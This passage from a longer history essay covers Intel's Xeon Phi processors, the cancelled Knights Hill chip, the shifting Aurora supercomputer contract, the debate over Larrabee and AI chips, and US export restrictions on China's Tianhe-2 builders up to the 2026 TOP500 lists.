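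The machine-learning test was AlexNet, an image-recognition neural network, and its result falls in the range of 2 to 5.3 times. The paper does not compare Knights Landing with an NVIDIA GPU, which was the alternative for a buyer who wanted to train neural networks in 2016. Intel's 2008 paper on Larrabee also lacked a comparison with an NVIDIA GPU.

Supercomputing centres bought the chip in large numbers. Sewell (2017), Intel's director of Xeon Phi products, counted 14 machines with Xeon Phi processors on the TOP500 list of November 2017, with a combined speed of more than 80 petaflops (a petaflop is 1,000 TFLOPS). Three were in the top ten: Trinity (14.1 petaflops) and Cori (14.0) in the United States, and Oakforest-PACS (13.5) in Japan.

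Intel also made Knights Mill, a version for neural networks, and in a June 2017 press kit promoted it for training deep learning models (Intel, 2017). It had 64 to 72 cores and fitted the same socket as Knights Landing. AnandTech's *The Larrabee Chapter Closes* describes it as essentially the same chip optimised for deep learning. Intel gave up some double-precision speed for faster arithmetic at lower precision, which is usually enough for neural networks. Sewell reported in November 2017 that the chip was in production and that systems would be available by the end of the year.

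### Knights Hill and the first Aurora

In November 2014, before Knights Landing was on sale, Intel announced its successor, Knights Hill. Intel planned to make the chip on its 10 nm process and build in its Omni-Path network technology. The following April, the US Department of Energy chose Knights Hill for Aurora, a supercomputer at Argonne National Laboratory near Chicago. Intel was to deliver Aurora in 2018, with a peak speed of 180 petaflops. The contract was worth more than $200 million and included Theta, a smaller machine that used Knights Landing.

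Intel's slides about the contract, *Ushering in a New Era* (2015), show how much Aurora depended on lower power consumption. It was to have more than 50,000 nodes, or separate computers, so each would have had a peak of at most 3.6 TFLOPS, not much more than a single Knights Landing. But the whole machine was to use 13 megawatts, so it would have delivered about 14 GFLOPS per watt, compared with 5 for Theta. Much of that improvement would presumably have had to come from the 10 nm process. The contract also had an option to expand Aurora to 450 petaflops.

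The first public sign of trouble came in May 2017, when the department's budget request left Aurora out. TOP500 (2017) reported that the request described a shift at Argonne to an "advanced architecture" suited to machine learning and capable of more than an exaflop (1,000 petaflops). A department spokesman told insideHPC, "On the record, Aurora contract is not cancelled" (*Is Aurora Morphing into an Exascale AI Supercomputer?*, 2017).

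Intel dropped Knights Hill that November. Trish Damkroger, a general manager in its data centre business, wrote in a blog post that Intel would replace the chip with "a new platform and new microarchitecture specifically designed for exascale". When Feldman (2017) asked why for *Intel Dumps Knights Hill, Future of Xeon Phi Product Line Uncertain*, Intel cited changing "market dynamics" and the department's new date of 2021 for an exascale machine. Intel mentioned no problem with the chip, but Feldman wrote that many people believed development problems had forced the department to change the contract.

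Coghlan (2019), Aurora's technical lead, says in the presentation *Argonne's Aurora Exascale Computer* that in 2017 Knights Hill "was delayed" and the Department of Energy told Argonne to aim for an exascale machine in 2021 instead. She does not give a cause for the delay, but the most likely one is the serious trouble Intel was having with its 10 nm process at the time.

The delay to Knights Hill made it easier for the department to skip a 180-petaflop machine, but the department also had its own reasons to do so. Coghlan dates its interest in an earlier exascale machine to 2016, when it moved its target from 2023 to 2021. Science (2018) attributes the hurry to China, which had announced plans for an exascale computer by the end of 2020. ASCAC's *Meeting Minutes* (2017) also record Barbara Helland, the department's head of computing research, telling its advisory committee that her programme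 had received extra funds on condition that it delivered an exascale machine by 2021.

The U.S. Department of Energy (2019) announced the new contract, worth more than $500 million, in March 2019. Coghlan's presentation that August showed that each node of the new Aurora would combine Xeon processors with several GPUs based on Intel's new Xe design. Intel had originally planned to build Aurora from Xeon Phi processors, which descended from Larrabee, its attempt to make x86 cores do a GPU's work.

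The GPU, Ponte Vecchio, was also late. By October 2020, according to insideHPC's *DOE Under Secretary Dabbar's Exascale Update* (2020), the delay meant that Aurora would no longer be the first US exascale system. Frontier, which uses AMD processors and GPUs, became the first instead. Aurora's installation slipped to 2023.

### The end of sales

When it cancelled Knights Hill, Intel denied that it was dropping Xeon Phi altogether. Eight months later, on 23 July 2018, it announced the end of Knights Landing. Intel's *Product Change Notification 116378-00* (2018) gave customers until 31 August to place final orders and set 19 July 2019 as the last shipping date. Intel's *Product Change Notification 116905-00* (2019) discontinued Knights Mill, with final orders due by 9 August 2019 and shipments ending on 31 July 2020. In both notices, Intel attributed the decision to a shift in demand to its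 other products.

Intel had caused some of that shift itself. Without Knights Hill, a centre that bought Knights Landing had nothing to upgrade to. Intel's Skylake Xeon processors, released in 2017, also had AVX-512 and Omni-Path, two of Xeon Phi's selling points. Feldman nonetheless thought that most Xeon Phi customers would not have switched to a Xeon machine, because Knights Landing had more cores, higher peak speed and much better energy efficiency. The Next Platform judged that Xeon Phi had not been the success that Intel or many of its customers had hoped for.

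AVX-512 outlived Xeon Phi. It has 32 vector registers of 512 bits and eight mask registers, the same arrangement Abrash described for Larrabee. But Intel changed the encoding, so programs for Knights Corner had to be recompiled for Knights Landing. Two groups of AVX-512 instructions, one for fast exponentials and reciprocals and one for fetching scattered data early, appeared only in Xeon Phi. Tom's Hardware reports in *Intel throws in the towel on the processors* that Intel removed support for Knights Landing and Knights Mill from version 19 of the Clang compiler.

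The rest of AVX-512 is still in Intel's server processors, and AMD adopted it in 2022. Since 2021, most of Intel's PC processors have combined large cores with small ones from the Atom line. The small cores do not support AVX-512, so Intel disabled it in the large ones too. Panther Lake, Intel's laptop processor for 2026, also lacks it, although Knights Landing had paired an Atom core with AVX-512 ten years earlier.

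### Did cancelling Larrabee cost Intel the AI market?

Pat Gelsinger, who had backed Larrabee at Intel before leaving in 2009 and was chief executive from 2021 to 2024, thinks it did. In a 2019 oral history that The Chip Letter's *Intel's Larabee Legacy* quotes, he said that if Intel had continued with the project, NVIDIA would be "a fourth the size" it was. At MIT in December 2023, according to PC Gamer's *Intel CEO laments Nvidia's 'extraordinarily lucky' AI dominance*, he said that NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had worked very hard on graphics and then "got extraordinarily lucky" with AI. He made a milder claim at NVIDIA's own conference in 2025, where TechPowerUp reported him saying that the future "could have been different". He also gave Huang credit for staying with the idea.

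Bryan Catanzaro, NVIDIA's vice president of applied deep learning research, replied to the MIT remarks on social media. He had worked on Larrabee applications at Intel in 2007 and moved to NVIDIA in 2008 to work on machine learning. TechSpot's *Intel CEO says Nvidia was "extremely lucky" to become the dominant force* quotes his explanation of NVIDIA's success: "It came from vision and execution. Which Intel lacked." Both men had a stake in the question, since one was defending a project he had backed and the other was defending his employer.

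The main problem with Gelsinger's argument is that Intel did continue with the architecture. It introduced Knights Ferry within about a week of giving up on the graphics card in 2010, and was still shipping Knights Mill in 2020. Deep learning took off during those ten years. Intel had a many-core chip on sale for most of them, but did not offer one designed for neural networks until late 2017.

The argument is stronger if it focuses on the consumer card Intel cancelled, because cheap consumer cards mattered to early deep learning. Researchers trained AlexNet on two NVIDIA gaming cards in 2012. Larrabee cards in millions of PCs might have given students and researchers a reason to write software for them, which a supercomputer accelerator could not do.

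But gamers would have had to buy it first, and Forsyth said in 2010 that nobody would buy the first chip. Later versions would have had to overcome the power problem that Piazza and Pharr described, and would have needed the programming tools that Pharr found missing at Intel. NVIDIA, by contrast, had released CUDA, its system for general-purpose programming on GPUs, in 2007. The Chip Letter also quotes a response from Bryan Cantrill, a software engineer, who calls Larrabee an "unusable disaster" and argues that NVIDIA already had a clear lead in 2009 and that Intel would have needed software skills it had long struggled to develop.

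Gelsinger's claim is easier to defend if it is only that Intel suffered from having no competitive GPU when demand for AI chips took off, but that would not show that Larrabee was the GPU Intel needed. The Chip Letter quotes a member of the Larrabee team who wrote that Intel already had a good graphics team "begging to be allowed" to build a large conventional GPU, and that management did not want one.

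Intel's later record also supports Catanzaro's point about execution. By the time Gelsinger made his 2025 remarks, Intel had cancelled another AI chip, Falcon Shores. TechPowerUp thought Intel was probably regrouping around a successor, Jaguar Shores, which industry observers expected in 2026.

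## Tianhe-2 and the 2015 US export restrictions on its builders

Tianhe-2, or Milky Way-2, was a Chinese supercomputer with more Xeon Phis than any other. It took first place on the TOP500 list in June 2013 and held it for three years. The National University of Defense Technology (NUDT), which belongs to the Chinese armed forces, built it for the national supercomputing centre in Guangzhou.

According to TOP500 (2013), the machine had 16,000 nodes, each with two Xeon processors and three Knights Corner cards. That makes 32,000 Xeons and 48,000 Xeon Phis. Each Xeon had 12 cores at 2.2 GHz, and each core could do eight double-precision operations per clock. Each Xeon Phi had 57 cores at 1.1 GHz, and each core could do 16. The peak was therefore

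Xeons: 32,000 × 12 × 8 × 2.2 GHz = 6.8 petaflops

Xeon Phis: 48,000 × 57 × 16 × 1.1 GHz = 48.2 petaflops

or about 55 petaflops in total, 88% of it from the Xeon Phis.

On Linpack, the benchmark that determines the TOP500 ranking, Tianhe-2 reached 33.9 petaflops, or 62% of its peak. Its TOP500 (2013) entry lists its power consumption as 17.8 megawatts. The American machine Titan, which used NVIDIA GPUs, reached 65% of its peak and did slightly more work per watt. Sequoia, which had no accelerators, reached 85%.

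Jack Dongarra, a TOP500 editor, visited NUDT's development site in May 2013. He reported that the network between the nodes, the operating system, the front-end processors and the software were mainly Chinese, and that NUDT used Intel only "for the main compute part". NUDT therefore depended on an American company for nearly all of Tianhe-2's speed.

### The refused licence

Intel sold Xeons and Xeon Phis to Inspur, a Chinese server maker that helped build Tianhe-2, rather than directly to the Chinese centres. In August 2014 the US Commerce Department told Intel that it needed an export licence to ship these chips for certain Inspur supercomputer projects. Intel stopped shipments immediately and applied for a licence, which the department refused, according to Intel's spokesman, Chuck Mulloy, in Xinhua's *Experts blast U.S. for blocking supercomputer tech exports to China* (2015). China Economic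 Review's *US agencies block exports to Chinese supercomputer projects* dates the refusal to late autumn.

"We don't believe the license was necessary," Mulloy said, pointing out that anyone in the world could buy these chips off the shelf. But the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which govern most US exports of commercial goods, can require a licence for ordinary products if the buyer might use them for nuclear weapons. The department can also impose that requirement on a single exporter by private notice. Intel's account fits this procedure, though the department did not publish its notice.

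On 18 February 2015 the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) put NUDT and the national supercomputing centres in Changsha, Guangzhou and Tianjin on its Entity List, which names foreign parties to whom exports need a licence that exports to other buyers do not. Inspur was not on the list. The press missed the notice until the website VR World reported it on 7 April, seven weeks later. Cavalotti (2015), in *US bans Intel Xeon exports to China's Supercomputer centers*, passed the story to a mailing list for supercomputer specialists the next day, and the major newspapers then reported it. That same week the US Department of Energy gave Intel the contract for Aurora.

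### What the listing required

The legal text of the restrictions is the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Certain Persons to the Entity List* (2015). The End-User Review Committee, which made the decision, is chaired by the Commerce Department and includes representatives of the State, Defense and Energy Departments and sometimes the Treasury. The committee can add a party to the list by majority vote but must be unanimous to remove one.

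To list a party, the committee needs "reasonable cause to believe, based on specific and articulable facts", that the party has acted against US national security or foreign policy interests, or poses a significant risk of doing so. The committee found that NUDT had used American processors, coprocessors and boards to build Tianhe-2 and its predecessor, Tianhe-1A. It added that the two machines "are believed to be used in nuclear explosive activities". In the EAR, that term covers research on nuclear weapons as well as their design, manufacture and testing, so a computer simulation could qualify.

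The rule had four main effects:

- Exporters needed a licence for all items subject to the EAR, however ordinary, and not only for fast processors.
- The requirement applied whenever one of the four was the buyer, an intermediary or the final user. It also covered resale from a third country and transfers within China, so a Chinese distributor could not legally pass American chips on to Guangzhou without a licence.
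- Exporters could not use any of the licence exceptions that the EAR provide for some shipments.
- Goods already on their way aboard a carrier on 18 February, under an actual order, could still be delivered.

BIS gave no advance notice. It argued that a warning would have encouraged the listed parties to speed up their purchases or set up aliases and new addresses.

For the four Chinese institutions, the rule set a policy of case-by-case review, under which officials judge each licence application on its merits. The same rule set a presumption of denial only for seven parties in Pakistan and the United Arab Emirates, listed for supporting the Haqqani Network, a militant group. Many reports nevertheless called the Chinese listing a ban. eWeek wrote that Intel and NVIDIA "have been banned" from selling processors to the four institutions, and Xinhua referred to a "Denial List". Clark (2015),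 in *U.S. Agencies Block Technology Exports for Supercomputer in China*, a Wall Street Journal report, quoted the notice as saying that licences are "usually subject to a policy of denial", but that phrase comes from the notice's general description of the Entity List.

This distinction did not help Intel, whose application had failed months before the listing. The refusal, not the listing, stopped the Tianhe-2 upgrade. The listing extended the licence requirement from one company's chips to every exporter and every product. US law restricts what BIS may disclose about licence applications, so it is hard to know whether other companies applied to supply the four institutions or whether any succeeded.

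The US government published no evidence of nuclear weapons work. The committee did not answer when The Register asked for its reasons (*US govt bans Intel from selling chips to China's supercomputer boffins*, 2015). The suspicion was plausible, since NUDT is a military university and the United States uses supercomputers for its own nuclear weapons. *Blocking of chip exports could backfire* (Welitzkin, 2015) reports that Horst Simon, deputy director of Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, criticised the restrictions but still thought the Commerce Department had serious security concerns. Outsiders, however, could not check whether the suspicion was correct.

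The Chinese institutions said little about the restrictions. CIO's *US blocks Intel from selling Xeon chips to Chinese supercomputer projects* reports that the Guangzhou centre declined to comment and that an employee told a reporter, "We are not very clear on this situation." Clark notes that Tianhe-2's designers had described it as mostly for scientific projects such as genome research, which does not rule out other uses. Xinhua, the state news agency, presented the restrictions as an apparent attempt to stifle Chinese competition, but relied on American experts for the criticism.

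### The upgrade without Intel

NUDT had planned to roughly double Tianhe-2's speed in 2015. VR World reported that the new peak would be 110 petaflops and that NUDT would use more of the same Intel chips, in an article that TOP500 republished in part as *Uncle Sam Shocks Intel With a Ban on Xeon Supercomputers in China* (2015). VR World also reported, without naming a source, that Intel had sold the first batch at a discount of nearly 70% and had hoped to make its profit on the second.

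The Next Platform reported a different plan, in which Knights Landing cards would add 45 petaflops. *Tianhe-2 Supercomputer Being Upgraded to 95 Petaflops* (Feldman, 2017) also names Knights Landing as the original choice. If these reports are right, the upgrade would probably have been late even with a licence, since Knights Landing did not come out until June 2016.

In July 2015 Lu Yutong, director of the Guangzhou centre, presented a replacement plan at a conference in Frankfurt. NUDT would keep the Xeons and replace the Xeon Phis with its own accelerator, the Matrix-2000, and hoped to finish in 2016. When Dongarra saw the machine in September 2017, the work was only about a quarter complete, according to his report, as quoted by HPCwire (2017).

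The Matrix-2000 was similar in outline to the chip it replaced. It had 128 in-order cores in four groups of 32, with cache coherence inside each group, and it connected to its host through PCI Express. Each core had two 256-bit vector units, and each of those had four double-precision lanes. The peak was therefore

128 cores × 2 units × 4 lanes × 2 × 1.2 GHz = 2,458 GFLOPS

or about two and a half times that of a Knights Corner card.

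Dongarra judged the Matrix-2000 about equal to Knights Landing and called it "an impressive result" for two years' work. The comparison is fair for peak speed, where the Matrix-2000 reached about 80% of a 68-core Knights Landing, but less fair for memory bandwidth. The Matrix-2000's eight channels of DDR4-2400 deliver at most 154 GB per second, about a third of what Intel claimed for Knights Landing's MCDRAM, so programs limited by memory bandwidth would have run much better on Intel's chip.

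TOP500's *June 2018* (2018) ranks the upgraded machine, Tianhe-2A, fourth. The table compares it with the original and with Sunway TaihuLight, the Chinese machine that overtook Tianhe-2 in June 2016.

| | Tianhe-2 | Tianhe-2A | Sunway TaihuLight |
|---|---|---|---|
| First listed | June 2013 | June 2018 | June 2016 |
| Xeon processors | 32,000 | 35,584 | none |
| Accelerators | 48,000 Xeon Phi | 35,584 Matrix-2000 | none |
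| Peak, petaflops | 54.9 | 100.7 | 125.4 |
| Linpack, petaflops | 33.9 | 61.4 | 93.0 |
| Power, megawatts | 17.8 | 18.5 | 15.4 |
| Linpack GFLOPS per watt | 1.9 | 3.3 | 6.1 |

NUDT had announced a peak of 95 petaflops for Tianhe-2A. The listed figure is higher for the same number of cores, presumably because the accelerators ran at a faster clock than planned.

Tianhe-2A still relied on American technology, using Intel's 2013 Xeons as hosts, and it had 3,584 more of them than Tianhe-2. The additional Xeons may have been spares, or stock that arrived before August 2014, but neither HPCwire nor Feldman explains where they came from. The origin of the Matrix-2000 is also partly uncertain. Dongarra told HPCwire that NUDT claimed to have had it made in China but did not want to disclose the manufacturing process.

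### Did the block backfire?

Most experts reporters consulted in April 2015 expected the restrictions to help Chinese chipmakers. Dongarra told Xinhua that they would "probably accelerate" the development of a Chinese processor for supercomputers. Simon told Clark that foreign customers would also see American manufacturers as less reliable. Hsu (2015) made the same case in *U.S. Blacklisting of China's Supercomputers May Backfire*. The Register cited Michael Hayden, a former head of the National Security Agency, who had written that month about an older limit on computer exports. Hayden had come to think that a healthy US computer industry mattered more than a lead in speed over any one country.

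The export block is unlikely to have led to Sunway TaihuLight, although China had the machine running sixteen months after the listing and built it entirely with Chinese processors. TaihuLight was almost three times as fast as Tianhe-2 on Linpack and used 40,960 processors of a new design, each with 260 cores. Designing and manufacturing such a chip and assembling the machine would normally take longer than the 22 months between Commerce's first contact with Intel and TaihuLight's appearance.

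TaihuLight's chips also came from an older family. Sunway BlueLight, an earlier machine in Jinan, already used homegrown processors, although HPCwire calls TaihuLight China's first supercomputer to do so. BlueLight was on the November 2013 list from TOP500 (2013) at 796 TFLOPS, with the ShenWei SW1600 chip. Before Tianhe-2 was finished, Engadget reported that China had chosen domestic chips for BlueLight knowing that it would not be the fastest machine. Slides by the National University of Defense Technology (2015) show a next-generation ShenWei system for the centre in Wuxi, where TaihuLight was later installed.

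The Matrix-2000 is better evidence for the critics. Feldman calls it NUDT's "plan B", and The Next Platform's *China Arms Upgraded Tianhe-2A Hybrid Supercomputer* (2017) attributes it to the halt in Xeon Phi shipments. Without the block, NUDT would have had little reason to put it in Tianhe-2. But the block probably created an urgent need for an existing chip programme rather than starting a new one. Lu described the accelerator in July 2015, less than a year after Commerce's notice to Intel, and Tianhe-2 already had Chinese front-end processors.

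At least one Chinese builder still used American designs. Dongarra listed three Chinese prototypes for an exascale machine: Tianhe-2A, TaihuLight and an x86-based machine from the company Sugon. Sugon's affiliate Higon obtained x86 technology through a joint venture with AMD that began in 2016, a year after the listing.

The block delayed Tianhe-2's upgrade by up to three years, or less if Knights Landing would have held it up anyway. Intel lost a large order. The critics were right about Intel's loss and the Matrix-2000, but China's effort to replace American processors was already well under way. The restrictions could not stop any nuclear weapons research that used the 48,000 Xeon Phis already in Guangzhou, which NUDT was still replacing in late 2017.

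### Tighter rules from 2019

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Entities to the Entity List and Revision of an Entry* (2019), which took effect on 24 June that year, added an alias and four addresses to NUDT's entry. BIS reported that NUDT had been using them to buy goods since 2015. The alias, Hunan Guofang Keji University, did little to hide the buyer, since "guofang keji" is Chinese for "defence technology", but a supplier who checked only the English name and address could miss the match.

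The revised entry also replaces case-by-case review with a presumption of denial. BIS did not explain this change and mentioned only the alias and the addresses in its summary of the revision. NUDT has therefore faced a presumption of denial only since 2019. The 2019 rule did not alter the entries for the three supercomputing centres.

The same rule listed Sugon, Higon, two related chip companies and the Wuxi Jiangnan Institute of Computing Technology, which BIS linked to the Chinese military. BIS named Sugon, the Wuxi institute and NUDT as the three organisations leading China's work on exascale computers. BIS also described the 2015 case more broadly, referring to "nuclear explosive simulation and military simulation activities", whereas the 2015 rule had mentioned only nuclear explosive activities.

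In April 2021 the US Bureau of Industry and Security restricted exports to the companies designing China's replacements for American chips. Its *Addition of Entities to the Entity List* (2021) covered the processor designer Phytium, two organisations behind the ShenWei and Sunway chips, and the supercomputing centres in Jinan, Shenzhen, Wuxi and Zhengzhou. Export licence applications for all seven faced a presumption of denial. According to Janes, Gina Raimondo, the US commerce secretary, said that supercomputers were vital to developing nuclear and hypersonic weapons. Zhao Lijian, a spokesman for China's foreign ministry, rejected what he described as US efforts to suppress China.

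These listings applied only to named parties, but in October 2022 BIS added rules based on what a buyer was building. Exporters now needed a licence to supply chips and many other items for any supercomputer in China with a peak of at least 100 petaflops in double precision, or 200 in single precision, within 41,600 cubic feet. Tianhe-2A, at 100.7 petaflops, was just above the double-precision threshold. The rules also extended the licence requirement to many foreign-made goods produced with American technology if they were meant for any of 28 listed Chinese parties. NUDT and the centres in Changsha, Guangzhou and Tianjin were among the 28, so they were still on the Entity List more than seven years after BIS first added them.

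Tianhe-2A was 31st on the TOP500 in June 2025, according to the TOP500 page for the Guangzhou centre, but it is missing from the June 2026 list. Its Linpack result would still have placed it 46th, so the centre probably retired or withdrew it. TaihuLight, which is two years older, was still 27th on the June 2026 list.

No exascale Tianhe machine has appeared in the ranking, but one could exist, since Chinese centres had largely stopped submitting results. The Express Tribune (2026) described the country's June 2026 entry as its first in three years. That machine, LineShine in Shenzhen, entered in first place with 2,198 petaflops on Linpack. It was still first in November, when TOP500 (2026) noted that China had reported no other big system.

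LineShine uses 304-core processors and no accelerators. Sun Yat-sen University's *SYSU-Led Supercomputer LineShine Tops 2026 TOP500 Global Ranking* (2026) describes the processors as domestically designed but does not name their manufacturer. In 2015, LineShine's chief designer, Lu Yutong, presented the plan to replace Tianhe-2's Xeon Phis. Lu now directs the national centres in Guangzhou, which BIS listed in 2015, and Shenzhen, which it listed in 2021.
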